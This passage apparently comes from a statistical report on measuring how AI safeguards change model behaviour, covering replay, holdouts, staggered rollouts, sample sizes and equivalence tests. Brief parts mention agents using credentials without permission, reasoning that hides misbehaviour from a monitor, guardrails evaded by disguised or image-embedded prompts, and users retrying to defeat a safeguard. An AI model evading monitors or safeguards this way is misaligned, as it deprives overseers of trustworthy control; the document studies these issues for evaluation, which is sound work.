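Because the company can switch the safeguard off, it can generate replies to the same conversation openings with and without it, using the same model version, settings and grader. The replies without the safeguard are the baseline, and the mix of requests is the same for both sets. None of OpenAI's studies does this, so the case for it is an inference from comparisons between models.

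The closest precedents are the replays in OpenAI's recent system cards. For coding tasks, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes giving the same openings to the old model and the new one. For chat, the GPT-5.6 card likewise compares one replay with another rather than with real traffic. Any distortion that affects both replays equally then cancels out. This matters because the GPT-5.5 card had acknowledged that its replayed chat rates were biased, sometimes significantly.

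In the GPT-6 Astra replay, a monitor flagged 34 of Astra's 54,218 tasks for severe misbehaviour, such as using credentials without permission, and 73 of Sol's. A fall this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the monitor relied on the models' reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour. Some of the fall could therefore be because the monitor missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. Removing the tasks where either model seemed aware of a test left a similar fall of about 57%, but it wouldn't correct for those missed cases.

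Using the same openings can also make a comparison more precise. Suppose a company replays 100,000 openings with and without a new system prompt and counts refusals:

| | Refused with safeguard | Answered with safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Refused without safeguard | 440 | 60 |
| Answered without safeguard | 120 | 99,380 |

Refusals rise from 500 to 560. The model refuses 440 openings both times and answers 99,380 both times, so the estimated change depends only on the 180 that switched, 120 from answer to refusal and 60 from refusal to answer. The standard error of the net change is about √(120 + 60), or 13, which gives a 95% interval of 34 to 86 extra refusals. If the company had used a different set of 100,000 openings for each side, the standard error would be about √(500 + 560), or 33. The interval would then run from −4 to 124, and the same rise would not be statistically significant.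 McNemar's test is the usual significance test for pairs like these.

Pairing helps only if the same openings tend to give the same result. Whether a model refuses depends mostly on the request, so pairing should work well for refusals. But if a model lies about its tools once in every 500 replies, more or less at random, the openings where it lies will hardly overlap between the two replays, and pairing will help very little. When OpenAI used pairing to compare GPT-5.5's replayed rates with its real ones, the intervals barely changed.

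A model usually words its reply differently each time, so some openings will switch between being refused and being answered even if the safeguard does nothing. The company can see how many by replaying the openings twice without the safeguard. If about 60 switch in each direction, the 60 refusals that disappeared in the example are probably noise, and so are about half of the 120 new ones. To find the requests that the safeguard affects, the company would have to replay the openings that switched several more times.

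How to run the replay depends on the safeguard:

- For a blocking classifier, the company can generate one reply to each opening and run the classifier on it. Every difference then comes from the classifier, and none from random variation in the replies.
- For a system prompt, it needs only the old and new prompts and the same model.
- For further training, it has to keep a working copy of the old model.
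- For a fallback, it can have both models answer the flagged openings and ask a grader which reply is better.

The replay also has to include the right parts of the system. OpenAI's chat forecasts for GPT-5.5 covered the model without the other safety measures around it, so adding a classifier would not have changed them. Sheahan and Carroll ran the full set of safety measures. To test one safeguard, a company should leave all the others on in both replays.

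Distortions from replaying cancel out only if they affect the results with and without the safeguard equally, and even then they can hide an effect. Suppose a safeguard doubles calculator hacking from 35 to 70 cases per 100,000, but replaying conversations reproduces only one in twenty of those cases. If the company replayed 100,000 openings each way, it would see about two cases without the safeguard and four with it. The ratio would be right, but the counts would be too small to distinguish the increase from chance.

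### After the first reply

Replay stops after one reply, so it can't show what the user would have done next. If a classifier blocks a nurse's question about overdoses, replay records one refusal but can't show whether the nurse would have given up or rephrased the question and got an answer.

OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not improve its forecasts much. That result may not hold for safeguards. Two successive models often give similar replies, so the conversation may continue similarly, whereas a refusal almost inevitably changes the next message.

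Replay also can't measure effects that build up over a long conversation. Even if an opening includes fifty earlier exchanges, the old system wrote all the replies in them. If a safeguard makes every reply slightly colder, a user might become less open over several weeks, but replay would show only one slightly colder reply at the end of a warm conversation. Openings from after the launch would already be shaped by the safeguard, so a replay with the safeguard off would start from a conversation that might never have happened that way.

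A replay will also probably miss very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the openings where trouble is likely, then correcting the failure rates for the oversampling. For example, if a company includes conversations about weapons at 50 times their normal frequency, it counts each failure in them as one-fiftieth of a case. Finding rare failures then takes fewer replays, provided that the company knows which kinds of conversation are likely to produce them. This doesn't help if the failure depends on a new tool or ability, because no old conversation contains a request that uses it.

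## How can a change be attributed to the safeguard?

Replay shows how a safeguard changes the next reply to an old message, but not how it affects live conversations. To measure that, the company has to compare real rates with a baseline, and a gap between the two can have many causes. Microsoft's experimentation team gives the example of a product whose users become less engaged after a new feature comes out. By then, other releases have changed the product, and its users and the world have changed too, so it may be impossible to tell whether the feature caused the drop.

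When Fable 5 returned in July, the new coding classifier and the new subscription terms took effect at the same time, so even a perfect forecast from June's traffic couldn't have shown which of them caused any rise in refusals.

To isolate the safeguard's effect, the company needs to observe people who lived through the same events without it.

### Withholding the safeguard at random

In a randomised holdout, the company switches the safeguard on for everyone except a small group chosen at random. News stories, exams and other releases affect both groups equally on average, so any difference too large to be chance comes from the safeguard. If the model refuses 0.55% of requests with the safeguard and 0.40% in the holdout, the safeguard added about 0.15 percentage points, whatever the rate was last month.

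The company has to decide whether to randomise conversations, users or whole accounts. Randomising conversations gives the largest sample, but the same person can end up in both groups. Someone who gets a refusal can keep asking in new chats until the safeguard is off in one of them. This defeats the safeguard and adds requests it has already blocked to the holdout, so the two groups no longer receive the same mix of requests.

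Randomising users avoids most of this, although a person with two accounts can still be in both groups. It also lets the company see whether people who encounter the safeguard change what they ask or stop coming back. For business customers, the company may have to randomise whole organisations because, as Microsoft notes, some administrators want every employee to have the same experience. But there are far fewer organisations than users, and one large customer can dominate a group. Microsoft also advises checking whether the groups differed before the experiment began.

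Random assignment shows the effect of switching the safeguard on, which differs from the effect of any particular conversation. *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (Fresh and Shin, 2026) describes a hypothetical experiment in which a therapist and an internet troll each get a chatbot set to be rude. The therapist calms it down, while the troll trades insults with it. Comparing the rude conversations with the polite ones would therefore partly reflect differences between the users.

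An analyst can easily bias a test of a safeguard by comparing only the conversations that reached a fifth message. Users who gave up after a refusal are missing from one group, while similar users remain in the other, so the comparison is no longer random. The analyst should compare everyone in the two groups, including people who left.

With a blocking classifier, the company can run the classifier silently in the holdout and compare flagged users in the two groups from their first flagged message onwards. Before that message, the classifier has not affected either group, so the flagged users are still comparable. This comparison is more precise because it leaves out the great majority of users, whom the classifier never affected.

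The safeguard can also affect the holdout indirectly. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on video recommendations, explains that the behaviour of users who get a change can feed into shared parts of the system, which shifts everyone else's recommendations in the same direction and shrinks the measured effect. Only 10% of users got the change in that experiment, which limited the problem. In a test with a safety holdout, nearly everyone usually gets the safeguard, so if the company trains its next model on user conversations, the holdout's users will get a model trained mostly on conversations with the safeguard. This matters much less if the test ends before the next round of training.

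### The people left unprotected

A holdout denies some people a protection that the company believes in. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, points out that testing a refusal policy this way means deliberately answering risky requests that the policy would refuse. Spotify warns in its guide to holdouts that withholding a critical safety feature may not be acceptable.

Withholding a safeguard from some users to measure its effect can go badly, as it did at TikTok, although that case involved a video feed and not a chatbot. The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users “by design”*, citing Bloomberg's account of a sealed company document, reports that TikTok changed its algorithm in 2021 to stop flooding people with harmful content. It kept 10% of US users on the old version for up to a year to find out whether the safer feed was less "sticky". The group included a 16-year-old who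 saw a stream of videos about suicide and self-harm and died by suicide in February 2022.

TikTok's own review recommended a seven-day holdout of less than 1%. A former leader in its trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the group was too large and should have excluded minors and content such as suicide videos.

Carville (2026) reported that two US senators called the decision to run the test "depraved". In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026), the senators accept that "testing for effectiveness is common practice", but they object to including minors and to measuring engagement, and ask whether TikTok assessed the risks beforehand. Carville and Mekelburg reported in *TikTok accused by New York AG of secretly testing safety features* that New York's attorney general added the experiment to a lawsuit in October. TikTok replied that such tests are routine and denied that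 they make the platform less safe for the users involved.

The simplest way to reduce the risk is to make the holdout smaller and shorter. Going from 10% of users for a year to 1% for a week cuts the total time users spend unprotected by a factor of about 500. It also makes the estimate less precise, and on a large product it still exposes many people. TikTok calculated in its review that a 1% group would leave at least 1.8 million US users without the update.

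Another option is to withhold the safeguard only from low-risk conversations. A company could keep a self-harm safeguard on for minors and for anyone who mentions suicide, and switch it off for a random group of adults asking about code or recipes. This is a good way to look for side effects, because the safeguard wasn't meant to affect those conversations. But the results won't apply to riskier conversations, and side effects may be worst in harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a chemistry teacher's questions.

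The company can also give everyone a safeguard and randomise between the old version and the new one. Nobody gets less protection than before, but the test measures only the difference between the versions. If both make the model equally worse at chemistry, the test will not detect the decline.

These replies are convincing for a system prompt that might make answers colder or less useful, because nobody knows before the test which group will be better off. They are much weaker for a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons. An attacker could open accounts until one landed in the holdout, so even a 1% holdout would be a serious gap. For such a safeguard, comparing old and new versions is probably the only defensible randomised test.

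If the company can't switch the safeguard on everywhere at once, it can choose at random who gets it first and compare the model's behaviour for them with its behaviour for those still waiting. Some people would have had to wait anyway, so the comparison doesn't leave more people unprotected.

### Running the safeguard silently

Shadow deployment shows which live requests a safeguard would block, before it can wrongly refuse any user. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor designed to catch plausible but fabricated output from a working AI agent system. On the first day in shadow mode, a rule that looked for repeated boilerplate fired on a star-rating field that about ten content sources legitimately shared, a mistake it would have repeated every day. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without firing.

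Those 26 days are good evidence that the fix worked, but they don't show that the monitor would catch a real failure, because it caught nothing in that time. The developers relied on a separate offline test for that evidence, and the monitor caught all six failures they had set up.

A shadow deployment can't show how people would respond to the safeguard. Suppose a user asks a question that the classifier flags but doesn't block, gets an answer, and asks five follow-up questions that it also flags. The log would contain six flags, but if the classifier had been blocking questions, the user might have left after one refusal or rephrased the question ten times. Cunningham and colleagues' month of shadow deployment has the same limitation, so their flag rate only predicts what the refusal rate would be.

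The method also suits some safeguards better than others. A classifier only has to read the conversation, but to test a new system prompt or a retrained model, the company has to generate a second reply that the user never sees, which amounts to replay on today's messages.

The ethical objection to holdouts applies here too. While a new safeguard runs in shadow mode, everybody goes without it.

### Comparing places that get the safeguard at different times

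Companies often release a change in one region before another. Change.org did this with an AI writing tool, and *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used the staggered dates to estimate that the tool changed how people worded petitions without making them more successful.

The regions may have differed all along, so comparing them after the launch isn't enough. Difference-in-differences compares how much each one changed:

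effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose a company switches on a safeguard in some countries and these are the refusal rates:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard on | 0.30% | 0.55% | +0.25 points |
| Safeguard off | 0.28% | 0.38% | +0.10 points |

The estimated effect is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the safeguard with the whole 0.25.

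The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that refusals in the treated countries would also have risen by 0.10 points without the safeguard. The two groups don't need to start at the same level. The assumption can't be tested directly, because nobody can observe what would have happened in the treated countries without the safeguard. Analysts usually check whether refusals in the two groups moved together before the launch. This helps, but it can't rule out a later event that affects only one group, such as exams in one country.

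The assumption also depends on whether the analyst measures the change in percentage points or as a percentage. In the comparison countries, refusals rose by 0.10 percentage points, or 36%. If the treated countries had started at 0.60%, their expected rate without the safeguard would be 0.70% using the rise in points, but 0.81% using the percentage rise. An observed rate of 0.75% would then look like an increase by the first method and a decrease by the second. The problem is small when the groups start at similar rates, as they do in the table.

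A company also rarely chooses at random which countries get a safeguard first. It may start where a harm is most common or where regulators are pressing hardest, and refusal rates may already be changing faster there.

### Google Search's warning messages

The fullest published example of this design concerns a search engine, not an AI model. When someone searches Google for child sexual abuse material, a box at the top of the results warns that the material is illegal. The box used to focus on how to report it. On 12 February 2025, Google replaced the box in eleven regions with one that stresses the consequences of looking for the material and links to confidential help. In *Deterring Searches for Child Sexual Abuse Material on Google Search*, Umbach, Hunt and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at Google, studied whether the new message discouraged people from searching again.

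The treated group was nine of the eleven regions. The researchers left out South Korea, where Google had found no help service to link to, and the United Kingdom, where the old message already offered one. The comparison group was Austria, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, where Google never showed such a box. The main analysis used 696,653 search sessions from the treated group and 371,673 from the comparison group, each containing at least one search for abuse material. The outcome was whether the person made another such search in the same session.

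This is a sensible way to define the sample because the first search happens before the person sees the message. The message therefore can't affect whether that session counts, unless the person saw it on an earlier visit.

The new message reduced repeat searches by an estimated 3.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 5.0. When the researchers used only the treated countries in Europe, which are more like the comparison group, the estimate was 5.6 points. The effect took about two weeks to become statistically significant.

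The results looked odd in the fifth and sixth weeks after launch. The researchers checked the news and found that Danish police had arrested a former politician over abuse material, and Austrian police had moved against self-described "pedo-hunters" who were attacking gay men. Curious readers probably searched for the story once and stopped, so many sessions in the comparison countries would have had no repeat search. That would have made the new message look less effective. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers looked for it only after seeing the odd results. With five comparison countries, one arrest can visibly distort the result.

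The test for parallel trends found no significant difference between the groups before launch (p = 0.33), but it used only about three weeks of data and could easily have missed diverging trends. The period was short because the researchers could look back only so far under Google's privacy rules and took until April to agree on a comparison group.

They also tried comparing languages within the same country, such as English and Spanish in the United States, where only the English message had changed. National news would affect both groups, so this could have been a better comparison. But the groups' trends were not parallel before launch, so the researchers abandoned the comparison.

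Only 0.73% of sessions in the treated countries included a click on a link to help. In the United Kingdom, where Google also redesigned the message, the share rose from 0.5% in the month before launch to 1.7% in the month after, but there was no comparison group for this increase.

People in the treated countries saw a warning throughout, so the study measures the difference between two warnings and can't show how well either works compared with none. It also follows people only to the end of a session, and someone who gave up looks the same in Google's logs as someone who went to the dark web. Umbach and colleagues recommend that companies introduce such warnings through a randomised trial.

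Google could use the same classifier to count users' next searches before and after the launch. An equivalent study of a chatbot would be harder because the safeguard changes the reply, and the reply shapes everything the user writes next.

### Refusals the model would have made anyway

A classifier can block a request that the model would have refused on its own. Suppose a new classifier blocks 100 requests a day, and the model would have refused 70 of them. The total number of requests blocked or refused rises by only 30 a day. Someone who counts all the classifier's blocks will overstate its effect on users by a factor of more than three.

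Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, measured how a guardrail and the model behind it divide the refusals between them. When the guardrail blocks a request, a fixed message replaces the model's reply, so every refusal comes from one or the other and is easy to assign. The guardrail's share is

share = guardrail's blocks / (guardrail's blocks + model's refusals)

The researchers used one guardrail that reads text, two models and 100 harmful test prompts for each combination of model and disguise:

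- They put the request in an image, which the guardrail couldn't read. The guardrail blocked nothing, and its share was 0%.
- They disguised the request, for example as a coding exercise, and gave the guardrail the text as an attacker would send it. It blocked 28 to 30 prompts and the model refused another 34 to 44, for a share of 41% to 45%.
- They gave the guardrail the undisguised request, which a real guardrail would never see. It blocked 98 prompts and the model refused about one, for a share of 99%.

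All three would look the same in a table that gave only the total number of refusals. The shares come from attacks designed to get past the guardrail, so they don't indicate what a company would find in ordinary traffic. They also don't measure the guardrail's effect, because a guardrail that blocked exactly the prompts the model was about to refuse could have a share of 100% and change nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure the effect by comparing the results with those for the same prompts without a guardrail.

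A company can do the same by sending blocked requests to the model without showing anyone the replies. A holdout also accounts for the overlap, as long as the company counts every refusal in both groups, whether from the classifier or the model.

### When blocked users rephrase or leave

Users' reactions to refusals complicate all of these designs. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) interviewed people who had sought mental-health support from chatbots. Some came to accept a refusal as the machine trying to be safe. One participant switched from ChatGPT to Gemini.

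Kireyev estimated how often refusals drive people away, using public logs from 15 models. A model's replies are partly random, so it sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Comparing what users did after a refusal with what they did after an answer therefore approximates an experiment. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal made the user less likely to send another message, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

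Comparing refused users with everyone else would have been misleading, because people who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the reply. For one model, Koala-13b, the raw gap was 21 points, but after adjusting for the prompts it shrank to 3 and was no longer statistically significant.

In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals seemed to make people more likely to continue, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. When these users replied to a refusal, they repeated or escalated the request 78% of the time. Many of the conversations came from the same persistent people, and accounting for this made the standard error more than six times as large.

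The method assumes that nothing else about the prompts affects both the refusal and the user's next step. It also requires a model that refuses inconsistently, so it would reveal little about a classifier that always blocks the same request. The users were mostly enthusiasts and testers, and Kireyev warns against applying the figures to consumer products.

Retries raise the refusal rate and departures lower it. If a classifier blocks 100 people and each tries twice more without success, it produces 300 refusals. If all 100 leave, it produces 100 this week and perhaps none next week. Counting the share of users who get at least one refusal removes most of the effect of retries. To measure departures, the company can compare how many people in each randomised group are still active. In a staged rollout, departures are harder to separate from ordinary changes in traffic, and a shadow deployment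 doesn't cause any.

*When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) shows that users' reactions to a model can reverse a comparison between models. In its example, two models write equally usable routine emails, but one often writes excellent ones and is also much better at difficult emails. Its users are impressed and start asking for difficult emails, which fail more often than routine ones. Over two rounds, the better model succeeds 81% of the time and the worse one 87%. Replaying the same requests through both models would have ranked the better model first.

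A harmful safeguard could look good for the same reason. If it makes the model worse at hard problems, people may stop bringing them, and the success rate in a live test can rise. A company can detect this by running a replay alongside the holdout, or by comparing success rates within each kind of request.

Short holdouts protect users best, but they may end before users have adapted to a change. Li notes that people who have learned not to ask an old model certain questions may not discover that a new one can answer them until after the experiment ends. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, biologists who had already stopped using the model would not have noticed, so a one-week test could have missed much of the benefit.

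## How much data does it take to show a change, or to rule one out?

A one-week holdout can also fail because it contains too few conversations. The number it needs depends on how common the behaviour is, how much the safeguard changes it, and how many different people the conversations come from.

### Comparing two rates

Suppose a company grades n turns without a safeguard and n turns with it, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. The behaviour's true rate is p₁ without the safeguard and p₂ with it. If both rates are small, the difference between the two measured rates has a standard error (its typical chance error) of about

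√((p₁ + p₂) / n)

The usual 5% test reports a change when the measured difference is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short about half the time. For the test to succeed 80% of the time, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total:

p₂ − p₁ = 2.80 × √((p₁ + p₂) / n)

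Solving for n gives

n ≈ 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 20 to 30 cases per 100,000 turns, this is 7.84 × 0.0005 / 0.0001², or 392,000 turns on each side. The company would expect to find about 78 cases without the safeguard and 118 with it. It needs so many turns only because so few of them contain a case. A behaviour that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many turns to show the same proportional rise:

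| Rate without the safeguard | Turns per side if the rate doubles | If it rises by half | If it rises by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 per 100,000 | 4,700 | 15,700 | 329,000 |
| 20 per 100,000 | 118,000 | 392,000 | 8.2 million |
| 2 per 100,000 | 1.2 million | 3.9 million | 82 million |

OpenAI's samples were too small to reliably show changes in its rarest categories. Williams and colleagues report that unsafe replies about self-harm fell from 5.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 3.7 with GPT-5.4. The first figure comes from about 200,000 conversations, or roughly ten cases. Reliably detecting a fall of that size would take about 4 million turns for each model.

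The two groups don't have to be the same size, but the smaller one determines how long the test must run. If a company withholds a safeguard from 1% of users, it needs about 159,000 turns from those users to detect the rise from 20 to 30, even if it grades everyone else's turns too. Total traffic would have to reach about 16 million turns.

A change that affects only a small group of users is even harder to detect. Suppose the rise from 20 to 30 happens only among nurses, who send 1% of all turns. The company could collect 392,000 nurses' turns per side, which would take 39 million turns of ordinary traffic per side. If it looked only at the average over all users, the rate would rise from 20 to 20.1, and detecting that would take about 3.1 billion turns per side, or 80 times as much traffic. The company should therefore decide in advance which groups a safeguard might affect and sample from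 them deliberately.

All these figures are for a perfect grader and a single test at the end. Grading mistakes and daily checks both raise the number of turns required.

### Many turns from the same person

The formula also assumes that every turn is independent. In real traffic, a novelist working on a murder scene may get five refusals in one evening, which provide less information about the safeguard than five refusals spread across five people.

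Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. For a rare behaviour, ρ is roughly the chance that another turn from the same user will show the behaviour, given that one turn did. If each user contributes m turns, the company has to multiply its sample size by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 10 turns per user and a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so the company needs about 745,000 turns instead of 392,000. With 25 turns per user, the design effect is 3.4 and the company needs 1.3 million turns.

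If the company collected only the original 392,000 turns, at 10 per user, its chance of detecting the rise would drop from 80% to about 53%. If the analysis ignored the clustering, a test designed to report a nonexistent change 5% of the time would do so about 15% of the time.

According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most intraclass correlations (ρ) in practice are between 0 and 0.20, though the range is wide. The correlation among AI replies can be higher. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention by name, collected about 20 answers to each prompt and found a ρ of 0.258. The design effect was 5.9, so 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. The study grouped answers by prompt rather than by user, so a company would have to estimate ρ from its own traffic.

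Heavy users make the problem worse. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, a plan for a study of stroke patients, uses a version of the formula for clusters of unequal size:

design effect = 1 + ((cv² + 1)m − 1)ρ

Here cv is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. If users average 10 turns but a few send hundreds, cv might be 2. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect rises from 1.9 to 5.9, and the company needs 2.3 million turns per side.

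The company can avoid this by grading one random turn per user. The result is the rate for an average user, which may differ from the rate for an average turn if heavy users have unusual requests. Williams and colleagues graded only the last reply in each conversation, which removes clustering within conversations, but one person may still have contributed several conversations.

Otherwise, the company can keep all the turns and calculate clustered standard errors, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends for groups of related test questions. This method estimates from the data how closely results within a cluster move together, and widens the margin of error to match. If the data come from only a few dozen users, the margin of error also has to allow for the small number of users, as Anglin (2026) found in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to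 Large Language Models*.

The design effect applies when each user is on only one side of the comparison, as in a holdout. If the same users are on both sides, their habits partly cancel out in the comparison, and the company needs fewer turns than the formula gives.

### "No change found" is not "no change"

After a comparison, a company might say that it found a change, that it found no change, or that any change is smaller than a stated limit. Reports often treat the last two as the same, but a very small study will nearly always find no change.

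When Anthropic announced its first Constitutional Classifiers, it described the 0.38-point rise in refusals as "not statistically significant" and said that the classifiers did not substantially increase refusals of harmless requests. The first statement doesn't establish the second. If we treat the guarded and unguarded models as separate samples and assume that the unguarded model refused 2% of conversations, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.95, or nearly one extra refusal in every 100 conversations.

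To show that a change is small, the company has to choose a tolerance and then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside it. In the table, the tolerance is 5 cases per 100,000 turns in either direction.

| 95% interval for the change, per 100,000 turns | Change found? | Within the tolerance? |
|---|---|---|
| −6 to 14 | No | Unknown |
| −2 to 3 | No | Yes |
| 1 to 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 to 12 | Yes | Unknown |
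| 7 to 15 | Yes | No |

Someone who looked only at statistical significance would treat the first two rows alike, although only the second is reassuring. They would also worry about the third, where the change is real but too small to matter.

### Testing for equivalence

The formal version of this check is equivalence testing. Its null hypothesis is that the change is at least as large as the tolerance, rather than the usual one of no change. The most common method, two one-sided tests, checks separately whether the data rule out a rise that large and a fall that large. If each test uses a 5% level, passing both is the same as having a 90% confidence interval entirely inside the tolerance. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a 95% interval, which is stricter and can be used both to show a change and to rule out one as large as the tolerance, as in the table.

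Suppose the true rate is p on both sides and the tolerance is Δ. To pass both tests 80% of the time at the 5% level, the company needs

n ≈ 17.1 × p / Δ²

At a rate of 20 per 100,000, ruling out a change of 10 per 100,000 takes about 343,000 turns per side. Ruling out a change of 5 takes about 1.4 million, because halving the tolerance quadruples the data needed. The company also needs more data if the safeguard has a small real effect. If the rate has risen by 5, showing that the rise is less than 10 takes about 1.1 million turns per side instead of 343,000.

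In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a language model performed as well after compression (shrinking it so that it costs less to run) as before. None included a tolerance stated in advance, and five included too little information for Singh to assess the numbers.

Singh's sample sizes are somewhat too low. They give each of the two one-sided tests an 80% chance of passing, but when the models are truly equal, the chance of passing both is only about 60%. For example, Singh calculates that it would take 2,730 maths questions to show that two compressed models are within 2 points of each other, but an 80% chance of passing both tests would require nearly 3,800.

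Singh also found that equal totals can hide many individual changes. Of 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals, 145 showed identical accuracy, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right. A safeguard could leave the refusal rate unchanged while making the model refuse more homework questions and fewer dangerous ones. The company should therefore test for equivalence within each important kind of request, or use replay to count the requests whose outcome changes.

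### Choosing the tolerance beforehand

A large AI company can have the opposite problem, with so much data that trivial differences become statistically significant. With 100 million independent turns on each side, an ordinary test would usually detect a rise from 20 to 20.6 cases per 100,000 turns, or six extra cases per million. A rise that small doesn't matter if the cases are needless apologies, but it probably does if they are instructions for suicide. No statistical formula can determine how large a rise to tolerate, because that depends on the harm.

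The company should choose the tolerance before seeing the results, so that it can't pick a number that gives the answer it wants. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a tolerance of 5 percentage points because the gap between the better and worse groups of models it studied was 30 to 48 points. It also repeated the test at 3 and 7 points, so readers could see whether a different tolerance changed the conclusion.

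*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests that a known level of noise can also justify a tolerance. This is risky for safeguards, because if a model's rate of deception normally varies by 30% from week to week, a simple weekly comparison can't detect smaller changes, but that doesn't make a 30% rise in deception acceptable. The company needs a better comparison, such as a holdout, rather than a looser tolerance.

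If nobody set a tolerance in advance, the company can still report the smallest change that the data rule out. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this and warns that such limits do not prove equivalence. In one of its experiments, the data ruled out only effects of 0.427 standard deviations or more. The paper treats that result as inconclusive, which is right when the limit is larger than any tolerance the company could defend.

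### When no cases turn up

A new safeguard might also cause behaviour that nobody has seen before. If a behaviour has a true rate of p, the chance that n independent turns contain no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if a company finds no cases in n turns, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about

3 / n

By the rule of three, finding no cases in 100,000 turns means the rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, which would be 300 cases a day on a service with 10 million daily turns. The limit is much weaker for smaller groups. If nurses sent 2,000 of those 100,000 turns, their rate could be as high as 150 per 100,000.

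*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug companies use the rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. The rule assumes that researchers would have noticed any case that occurred, so *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers in a study looked for side effects.

Finding no instances of a behaviour can still be strong evidence that it isn't fairly common. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 harmful prompts that produces no harmful replies. This result is about 14 times more likely if the true rate is 0.5% than if it is 1%. But it is only 1.3 times more likely if the rate is 0.05% than if it is 0.1%, so it provides almost no evidence for one of those lower rates over the other.

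### OpenAI's limit for new kinds of misbehaviour

Along with their forecasts for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered a prediction that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at or above about 2.9 cases per 100,000 turns. They calculated this limit as follows:

1. The sample contains about 700,000 turns.
2. The audit will notice any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least 10 times in the sample.
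3. There are at most 10 new kinds, and the chance of missing any of them should be no more than 5%. Each kind therefore gets a 0.5% chance of being missed.
4. If a kind of misbehaviour should occur 20 times on average, there is a 0.5% chance that it will occur fewer than 10 times.
5. The limit is therefore 20 / 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

The rule of three would give a limit of 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample. OpenAI's limit is nearly seven times higher because it requires ten occurrences instead of one and allows for several new behaviours at once.

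Because the audit found nothing new, OpenAI can state a limit as well as report that it found no change. But the limit depends on the second step's assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that occurs ten times among 700,000 turns. If the audit could detect a behaviour only after 100 occurrences, the limit would be about 18 per 100,000. The assumed number of new kinds of behaviour matters much less, since allowing for 100 kinds instead of 10 would raise the limit only to 3.4 per 100,000.

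A company could test the audit by planting ten examples of an invented misbehaviour in the sample and checking whether the audit reports it. The company would need to repeat this with many misbehaviours, because some are much easier to recognise than others.

The calculation also treats turns as independent. If a new misbehaviour occurs only with a few heavy users, it is more likely to be missing from the sample than the calculation suggests. The limit also applies to each kind of misbehaviour separately, so ten new kinds, each just below the limit, could add up to nearly 29 cases per 100,000.

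### Estimating rates too low to count

For even rarer events, a company can deliberately produce more of them and then correct for the excess. It can do this for users' requests by oversampling risky conversations. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) does it for the model's replies, using a method called importance sampling.

They first make an unsafe version of the model by adjusting its internal activations, so that it gives harmful replies more often. They draw replies from the unsafe version and have a grader pick out the harmful ones. They then weight each harmful reply by how likely the real model was to write it:

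weight = probability from the real model / probability from the unsafe version

The estimated rate is the sum of the weights of the harmful replies, divided by the total number of replies. Suppose the unsafe version writes 500 replies to a request and 100 are harmful, but each harmful reply was 2,000 times less likely to come from the real model. The estimated rate is (100 / 2,000) / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the company had drawn 500 replies from the real model instead, it would probably have seen no harmful ones.

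In tests on small open models, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. The same experiments showed that testing each request only once can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once, choosing the most likely word at every step. When it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, could change the risk of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

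Angell and colleagues also used the estimated risks for 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the remaining 70%. The predictions were close, but both groups were rewordings of the same requests. Such a forecast could be wrong if a safeguard led users to ask for something new.

A company could estimate these risks for a sample of real requests with and without a safeguard. Angell and colleagues suggest using the method to evaluate safeguards, but they did not test any, and they used fixed lists of prompts instead of real requests. The method requires access to the model's weights, which the company has, and depends on the grader's accuracy. It can also miss harmful replies that the real model sometimes writes but the unsafe version rarely does.

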